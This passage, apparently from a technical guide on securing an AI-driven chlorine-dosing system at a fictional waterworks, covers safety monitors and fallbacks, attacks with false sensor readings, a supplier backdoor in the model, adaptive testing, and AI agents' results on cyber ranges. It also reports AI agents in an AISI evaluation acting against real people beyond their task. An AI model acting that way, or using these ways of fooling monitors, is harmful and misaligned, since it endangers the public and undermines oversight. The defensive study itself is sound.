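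A third approach blends the model's command with the fallback's. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fallback's share as *λ* = e^(−*βh*), where *h* measures how far the system is from the edge of its safe region and *β* sets how sharply the fallback takes over. If the tank is 0.02 mg/L above the edge and *β* is 50, the fallback's share is 37%. If the model then proposes 0.8 mg/L and the fallback 2.0 mg/L, the pump applies about 1.24 mg/L. Blending avoids sudden jumps, but it lets a compromised model keep some influence until the tank reaches the edge.

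### What guidance and standards require

CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when an AI system's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. It also recommends that functional-safety and incident-response procedures explain how staff can bypass or replace the AI system. CISA leaves the choice of thresholds to operators, who could use a calculation like the one for the tank.

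NIST's control SI-17 requires an organisation to list failure conditions and carry out a fail-safe procedure for each. The procedure can range from alerting an operator to shutting down a process. None of NIST's three general baselines includes SI-17, although the draft AI overlay proposes it. A plant could satisfy the control with a sheet of instructions, without calculating whether the operator would have time to follow them. The plant's list should include a low tank reading and a model server or monitor that has stopped responding.

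Aviation has a more specific standard, ASTM F3269. ASTM International first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021. It covers run-time assurance, the aviation term for this family of designs. A monitor checks a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when necessary. The standard gives developers a recognised way to argue that an aircraft is safe without proving that the complex function always behaves correctly.

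### Flight and vehicle tests

Run-time assurance has already saved a pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

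The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. To find out when pilots would want help, researchers had them dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then did not count a recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

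Singletary and colleagues tested their blending system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. A human pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on acceleration, altitude and position, and the system passed all 14 test points in five flights. In one test, the pilot asked for far more than the 4 g limit. A slight delay in the response of the aircraft's controls let the measured acceleration exceed the limit, though only by a fraction of a g, which shows why a limit needs a margin. In earlier outdoor tests, the same approach stopped a small drone travelling at over 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual fence.

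The evidence for learned controllers is thinner, since a human flew the VISTA in these tests. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. A safety pilot would be ready to take over, and the plan excluded adversarial interactions. For cars, the CyFence braking simulation described earlier included an attack on the controller, but CyFence relied on its sensor readings being correct. These tests therefore provide much stronger evidence that a monitor can contain bad commands than that it can withstand false measurements.

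### A monitor with false sensors

Designers can easily make the mistake of having the monitor read the same chlorine probe as the model. One false reading of 0.5 mg/L can then mislead both while the tank runs out of chlorine. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), which applies Simplex to drones under attack, describes a design that sends the sensor data to both controllers.

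Al-Eryani worked out when a monitor can tolerate false measurements. Suppose an attacker can falsify any *q* of the measurement channels. The monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting a system that is still well inside its limits only if any 2*q* channels can be removed and the rest still determine the system's state. Al-Eryani calls this condition 2*q*-sparse observability. It is also sufficient when there is no noise or delay.

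The number is 2*q* because the monitor has to distinguish between two competing explanations. Suppose the tank has two probes, one reading 0.5 mg/L and the other 0.1, and the attacker controls one of them. Either the water is fine and the second reading is false, or the water is nearly unprotected and the first reading is false. A third probe would settle the question because the two genuine probes would agree, whereas making the existing probes more accurate would not. If the attacker could control two probes, the works would need five.

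The monitor doesn't always need to track the full state, because it only has to detect danger. In Al-Eryani's simulated network of six cells, a monitor that had to track every cell could tolerate one false channel, while one that only had to keep the total load within a limit could tolerate three. In networks with a different layout, both monitors could tolerate the same number.

Trusted sensors help much more when there are enough of them to determine the system's state on their own. The simulated network had six measurements that phones could influence, plus some counters inside the base stations that phones could not falsify. With two counters, the monitor could still tolerate only one false measurement. Three counters were enough to determine the network's state, so the monitor could tolerate all six measurements being false.

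For the works, this means that the monitor's trusted sensors should be sufficient without the model's sensors. A chlorine probe wired directly to the monitor could meet this requirement for the tank, as long as an attacker could reach neither the wire nor the water around the probe. The conventional controller needs the same protection. If it multiplies its dose by the reported flow and an attacker changes the reading from 500 cubic metres an hour to 250, the water gets 1.0 mg/L of chlorine instead of 2.0. The works could give the controller a separate flow meter or, if the flow is constant, a fixed pump rate of about 17 grams a minute.

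If the works can't meet the condition, the monitor can consider every state consistent with the readings and switch if any of them is dangerous. With probes reading 0.5 and 0.1, it would act on 0.1. In Al-Eryani's simulation, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation never switched, and the load deviation reached 53 times the safety limit. A monitor that considered every consistent state switched in time, and the deviation peaked at 58% of the limit.

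These results come from a simplified linear model and assume the attacker controls the same channels throughout. The method also works out the state from a series of past readings, which take time to collect. If the works needed ten minutes of readings to decide which probe was false, it would have to switch at least 26 minutes before the violation instead of 16.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor and the safe controller run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash can break it. The works should run the monitor and the safe controller outside the model's server, in the PLC or on protected hardware, with a timer that switches to the conventional controller if the monitor stops responding.

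### Forced switching as denial of service

The cautious monitor also lets the attacker force the works into fallback whenever she likes, by making one probe read 0.1 mg/L. Al-Eryani shows that no monitor relying on the same channels can prevent this if an attacker can push the system to its switching threshold. Under this design, the attack causes a visible loss of service rather than an undetected safety failure.

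The harm an attacker can do by triggering a fallback depends on what the fallback does. At the treatment works, a fallback dose of 2.0 mg/L instead of 1.2 mg/L would use about 10 kg more chlorine a day, which the works could tolerate for a week. If a car stopped in a motorway lane after every suspicious reading, an attacker could cause a crash by triggering one. Designers should therefore judge a fallback by what would happen if an attacker triggered it every day.

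Repeated switching may also lead staff to turn the monitor off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably cause pilots to disable it. An attacker could exploit this by forcing harmless switches for a month, then starting the real attack once an operator had bypassed the monitor. The works should require two people to approve a bypass and should run the conventional controller during it.

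Auto GCAS also deactivates itself when a subsystem it depends on fails, because a faulty navigation system might otherwise make it pull towards the ground. If the monitor's probe fails, the works should instead switch to a fixed dose of 2.0 mg/L, which is much safer than letting an unchecked model continue.

### Fallbacks and skills that decay

A fallback that nobody uses can stop working without anyone noticing. If the works builds a longer pipe between the pump and the tank, the delay may rise from 10 minutes to 20, and the old threshold will be too low. The river may also change so much that the fixed dose no longer suits it. Engineers should recalculate the recoverable set after every physical change, even if the model and the monitor's code stay the same.

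As CISA warns, operators can also lose their manual skills, which Minnesota's utilities relied on in July 2026. The works could run on the conventional controller for one day a month and dose by hand for an hour of that day, while someone tests the water independently. The works should also feed the monitor a simulated low reading to check that the switch moves. Dosing would be slightly less efficient for about 3% of the year.

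### Components without a simple substitute

Simplex works well for chlorine dosing because a fixed dose is a crude but adequate replacement for the model. Nobody has a short, verified program that can recognise pedestrians in a camera image. If a car can no longer rely on its trained vision system, a conventional controller can apply the brakes but may be unable to follow the road.

A car travelling at 30 metres a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop. Without the camera, it has to steer through those 75 metres using a stored map, radar or the last trusted image. Radar and lidar can check for large obstacles independently of the camera, but they cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. The recoverable set is therefore much smaller than one calculated from the brakes alone. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest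 a safe circling path as the equivalent of a parked car.

Stopping may also leave a vehicle unable to do its job. If an ambulance's fallback is to park at the roadside, it could avoid every collision and the patient could still die. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work checks for immediate dangers such as collisions. It also considers whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints and avoid restricted areas with its remaining budget.

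## Combining the controls and testing them against adaptive attackers

The fictional waterworks now has controls on its messages, commands, network, model, readings and pump. An informed attacker may get past any one of them, but she would have to get past them all to do lasting harm. Combining the controls adds less protection if an attack that beats one is also likely to beat the next.

### Multiplying miss rates

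Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. In general, the chance that all three miss an attack is:

*P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses, if the first did) × *P*(third misses, if the first two did)

If an attack that passes the first layer passes each later one with probability 0.8, then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4% of attacks pass all three layers, 64 times the 0.1% that would pass if the layers were independent. Each layer might still miss only 10% of attacks when engineers test it by itself, so separate tests wouldn't reveal the dependence. With this much dependence, matching three independent layers would take 22 layers.

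Layers can fail together even if they share no equipment, because attackers differ in skill. If one attacker in ten is skilled and gets past each layer 80% of the time, while the others get past about 2% of the time, each layer misses about 10% of all attacks. Even if the layers fail independently for any one attacker, three layers together would miss 5.1% of attacks, nearly all of them by skilled attackers.

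Operators can measure the combined miss rate by running the same simulated attacks against every layer and counting what fraction get past all of them. That rate applies only to the attacks tested, and an adaptive attacker can practice on a copy of the system until she finds an attack that gets through.

### What the layers share

Most dependence at a plant comes from something that several controls have in common.

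| Shared item | Example at the works | Result of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The model, the anomaly detector and the safety monitor read the same chlorine probe | Altered water around the probe misleads all three |
| Credentials | One administrator account opens the firewall, the model server and the historian | An intruder with the password can change the rules, the model and the records |
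| Training data | The model and its input detector both learn from the historian | False records change the dose and make the false readings look normal |
| Vendor | One company supplies the model, the gateway and the monitor | A break-in at the company can compromise all three |

The consulting firm Booz Allen let AI models attack an isolated testbed with real industrial controllers. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), one gateway had live, authenticated sessions with 14 devices, including every programmable controller that the model had identified. A model that took over the gateway could command the controllers and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. Authentication and human supervision both depended on that gateway, so they were not two independent layers of protection.

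Sharing also has advantages. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the research organisation MITRE, describes common controls that are standard and reusable because many systems share them. A utility with five staff can hardly run separate accounts, suppliers and instruments for every control. It should count a shared control as one layer and use its limited resources to keep the safety monitor separate, because the monitor has to work when everything else has failed.

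An extra layer can reduce protection. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines defences whose developers had combined them with adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs altered to fool it. Many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added defence stops the attack used in training from finding effective adversarial inputs, the model never learns to resist them.

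### An outsider with a stolen login

An outsider wants to lower the chlorine for as long as possible without alerting the staff. She begins with an office worker's password. The firewalls block any route from the business network to the PLC, so she can reach only the historian's copy in the buffer zone. This slows her down, but she can still study years of readings and doses there.

She then steals an engineer's login. The jump host requires a second proof of identity and accepts sessions only during approved windows, which would stop many outsiders. But if she takes over the engineer's laptop during a repair, the jump host cannot distinguish her from the engineer.

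On the model server, she does not alter the model, because that would change its hash. Instead, she makes the server send false doses. Authentication does not stop them, because they come from the genuine server with its own key. The range and rate checks mean that the dose takes 40 minutes to fall to 0.8 mg/L and cannot go lower.

The process detector also misses the attack. Because the attacker has lowered the real dose, the detector predicts the low chlorine reading, and the difference between the predicted and measured values stays near zero. The monitoring agent detects the attack within minutes because its own copy of the model still proposes a dose of at least 1.2 mg/L from the same readings, and the mismatch raises an alarm.

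If nobody responds, the safety monitor is the last control. With the 1,000-cubic-metre tank, the chlorine falls to the switching threshold of 0.23 mg/L about two and three-quarter hours after the first false dose, and the conventional controller takes over. If the attacker settled for a dose of 1.0 mg/L, the tank would stay above the threshold, and only the agent's alarm could reveal her.

A forgotten modem on the PLC would let the attacker bypass the jump host, the model server and the gateway. She could then reprogram the PLC unless its key switch was set to "run". The monitor would still protect the water if it ran on separate hardware with its own control over the pump.

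### A backdoor from the supplier

In this version, the works buys its model from a supplier, and an intruder who has taken over the supplier's build system plants a backdoor triggered by cold, cloudy water. When a winter storm arrives, the correct dose rises to 1.8 mg/L, but the model keeps proposing 1.2 mg/L.

The signature is valid, the hash matches, and the monitoring agent's copy agrees because it has the same backdoor. These controls all compare the model with the version that the supplier approved, so a single break-in at the supplier defeats all three. The firewalls admit the file as a normal update, but they stop the intruder from sending the model instructions afterwards, so he has to wait for the weather to trigger the backdoor. The range and rate checks detect nothing yet, because the dose hasn't changed.

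The best chance to stop the attack is before release. An engineer who runs the new model on the 6.25 million input combinations and compares the results with the previous model's should notice that the dose no longer rises in cold, cloudy water.

During the storm, the process detector raises an alarm because the chlorine level is lower than predicted. A severe storm would set off the same alarm even with an honest model, so the operator may wait for the weather to pass. The water entering the tank has no chlorine left, so after about 94 minutes the safety monitor switches to the fallback, whose higher dose protects the pipes again.

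The intruder at the supplier had to defeat little more than the release test and the monitor, while the outsider had to get past several unrelated controls. If the supplier had also built the monitor, the intruder might have disabled it too. Kressel and colleagues warn that most organisations that acquire large language models have little or no way to determine the risk of running them. A small dosing model is easier to test, but the works still needs to buy its monitor from a different supplier or build its own.

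### How to run an adaptive test

These traces assume particular attacks, and a real attacker may find better ones. Tramèr and colleagues show how hard it is to test for such attacks. They used existing tools to defeat 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. Most of the defences added no robustness. Developers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an older defence without redesigning it for the new one.

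The works could apply their method like this:

1. **Assume that the attacker knows the design.** She has the model's weights, the detectors' thresholds and the monitor's program, but not the secret keys.
2. **State her access and budget.** She might control the model server and the flow message, own a year of the historian's records, and have 10,000 attempts on a simulation but only one on the plant.
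3. **Attack the whole system.** The test includes the model, the limits, the detectors and the monitor. If that is too complicated, the tester looks for one or two parts whose failure would be enough.
4. **Optimise against the detector.** With the cumulative-sum detector described earlier, the tester searches for the false readings that make the tank's lowest chlorine level as low as possible while keeping *S*ₖ ≤ *t* at every minute *k*.
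5. **Report the worst result.** The report gives the lowest chlorine level that any attack achieved, and how long it lasted.

The goal chosen in step 4 can determine whether a test finds the most dangerous failure. A tester who looked for the largest error in the dose might find an overdose and stop there, although an underdose is more dangerous at the works. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of fault in many evaluations, where even a perfect search could fail because it optimised a poor measure of success. They also prefer simple attacks because these are easier to diagnose and improve when they fail.

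Averaging results across attacks can understate how often an attacker could succeed. If two attacks each evade a detector in 40 of 100 recorded situations, the average evasion rate is 40%. But if they succeed in different situations, an attacker who picks the right one each time evades the detector in 80. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends reporting the best attack for each input. It also requires testers to design the attack after the defence is complete, and to design another if the developers change the defence in response.

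Few attackers may know every threshold, so a plant could run the test again for an attacker with less knowledge and report both results. The difference would show how much the control depends on secrecy. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues' 2026 study of Melbourne's pedestrian counters is a good example for testing industrial detectors, because it fixed the attacker's knowledge and access in advance.

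### Testing without endangering the plant

Testers can run most attacks in a software simulation of the chlorine pump, pipes and tank, where a day of dosing takes seconds. They should not try 10,000 attacks on a working pump. The simulation will miss faults in the real devices, however, such as a PLC that freezes when it receives an unexpected message.

A replica uses the same model of PLC, gateway and server as the plant, with the same settings, on a network that has no connection to it. Engineers can add the missing physics through a method called hardware in the loop:

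1. The real PLC calculates a pump speed and sends it down its usual output wire.
2. A computer at the other end reads the signal and calculates how much chlorine would reach the simulated tank.
3. The computer sends the PLC the current that a chlorine probe would produce at that level.
4. The PLC uses this reading in its next cycle, as it would at the plant.

The tank can run out of chlorine without harming anyone. But the hardware runs in real time, so 10,000 attacks lasting two and three-quarter hours each would take more than three years. It makes sense to search for attacks in the simulation and repeat only the ten or so worst on the hardware.

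Several laboratories combine these methods. NLR's *Security of artificial intelligence* describes a US national laboratory's energy platform that connects simulations to real devices, and a separate range for attacking AI models in isolation. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) uses operating data from METL, a facility that handles sodium for reactor research, to simulate attacks on 214 sensors and setpoints chosen from 11,899 data points. The normal readings are realistic, but the simulated attacks did not have to get past the facility's own equipment. In Booz Allen's tests, the models could not move anything physical until a person approved it.

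When the attacker is an AI agent, the test must also protect people outside it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation, and in a small number of runs they acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk evaluations, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. A waterworks testing with such agents should keep its replica offline and give it keys that the real plant doesn't accept.

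### What AI changes for the attacker

AISI measures how well models can attack by using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a company network and an industrial control system. Performance kept rising as models used more computing, with no sign of levelling off. Models have improved quickly since then.

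| Range | What it simulates | Reported results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A weakly defended company network; 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a person | Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version in 6 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system; 7 steps | Mythos Preview failed in April, and the newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts in May |
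| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no deliberately planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, reported in December |

Cooling Tower is the range most relevant to a waterworks, but it provides limited evidence. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the April model got stuck in the range's IT sections, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reports the later success, notes that both early ranges were small and undefended, and that the models began with access to the network. The models were also not penalized for setting off alerts.

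Zero Energy had much better security, including endpoint protection and signed or encrypted internal traffic, but it simulates office IT rather than operational technology (OT). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. A router error also gave the models more access than the designers intended, though Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that they still had no login credentials. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds the caveats that no person or AI responded to the intrusion, some Windows protections were off, and the goal was narrow. However, AISI thinks a human guide or a larger budget could improve the models' results.

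The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Models that anyone can download may be cheaper. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a long attempt on a range cost AISI about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though these figures cover all attempts, successful or not.

Dependence between layers is more dangerous when attempts are cheap. If an attempt cost $168 and failures had no consequences, an attacker would expect to spend about $2,600 to get one through at the 6.4% miss rate, compared with $168,000 at the 0.1% rate for independent layers. A plant can greatly increase both figures by detecting failed attempts and removing the intruder.

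Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each attack must be carefully tuned to the defence. That may no longer be true. In Zero Energy, AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools while attacking a network. An anomaly detector at a water plant could pose different problems, though.

The other industrial evidence comes from companies that sell security services. Booz Allen's models achieved all eight goals, and one went from the network's edge to its control zone in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and segmentation slowed the models or flagged their activity, and a local setting once stopped a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, which a well-run plant would restrict.

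Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports a test of ten models by the security firm Frenos. The best three produced workable plans against industrial systems in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The headline figure needs some caution because Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* puts the same three models' rate of complete success at only 17.9% to 31.9%. The models wrote their plans from information that Frenos supplied, and the plans sometimes relied on access the models didn't have.

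According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attacks exploited old weaknesses but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. In an intrusion at several Mexican government organisations, commercial AI identified a water-sector management interface as a route towards operational technology (OT). Investigators found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

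### What AI changes for the defender

Defenders can run the same models before attackers do, and they have the advantage of knowing the network. AISI used several of the models to review a computing system's configuration. One found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's workloads and data. The search cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the chain.

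The waterworks could try this with an exported copy of its firewall rules, accounts and gateway permissions. The model would need no connection to the plant, and an engineer could check each path it suggests on the replica. The exported files would be very useful to anyone who stole them, so the waterworks should run the review on a machine it controls or get strict terms from the provider.

Patching is harder to speed up. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. An office can often do that. A waterworks can patch its jump host and firewalls that quickly, but it may have to stop dosing to update its PLC. AI therefore probably helps OT defenders find problems faster than they can fix them.

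The NCSC also recommends taking systems offline if staff cannot scan, patch or monitor them. For a PLC, this should mean disconnecting it from outside networks while it keeps running the pump.

Monitoring has to become faster too. If an intruder can reach the control zone in 16 minutes, an operator has little time to investigate an alarm at three in the morning. The NCSC notes that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but a small utility doesn't have such a team on duty at night. The utility could have certain alarms trigger automatic responses. For example, if the output of the monitoring agent's copy of the model doesn't match the applied dose, the gateway could disconnect the model server and switch the pump to the conventional controller.

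Automatic isolation would be reckless at a plant that could not run without its model. At the waterworks, a false alarm at night would only use some extra chlorine, and an engineer could look for the cause in the morning.
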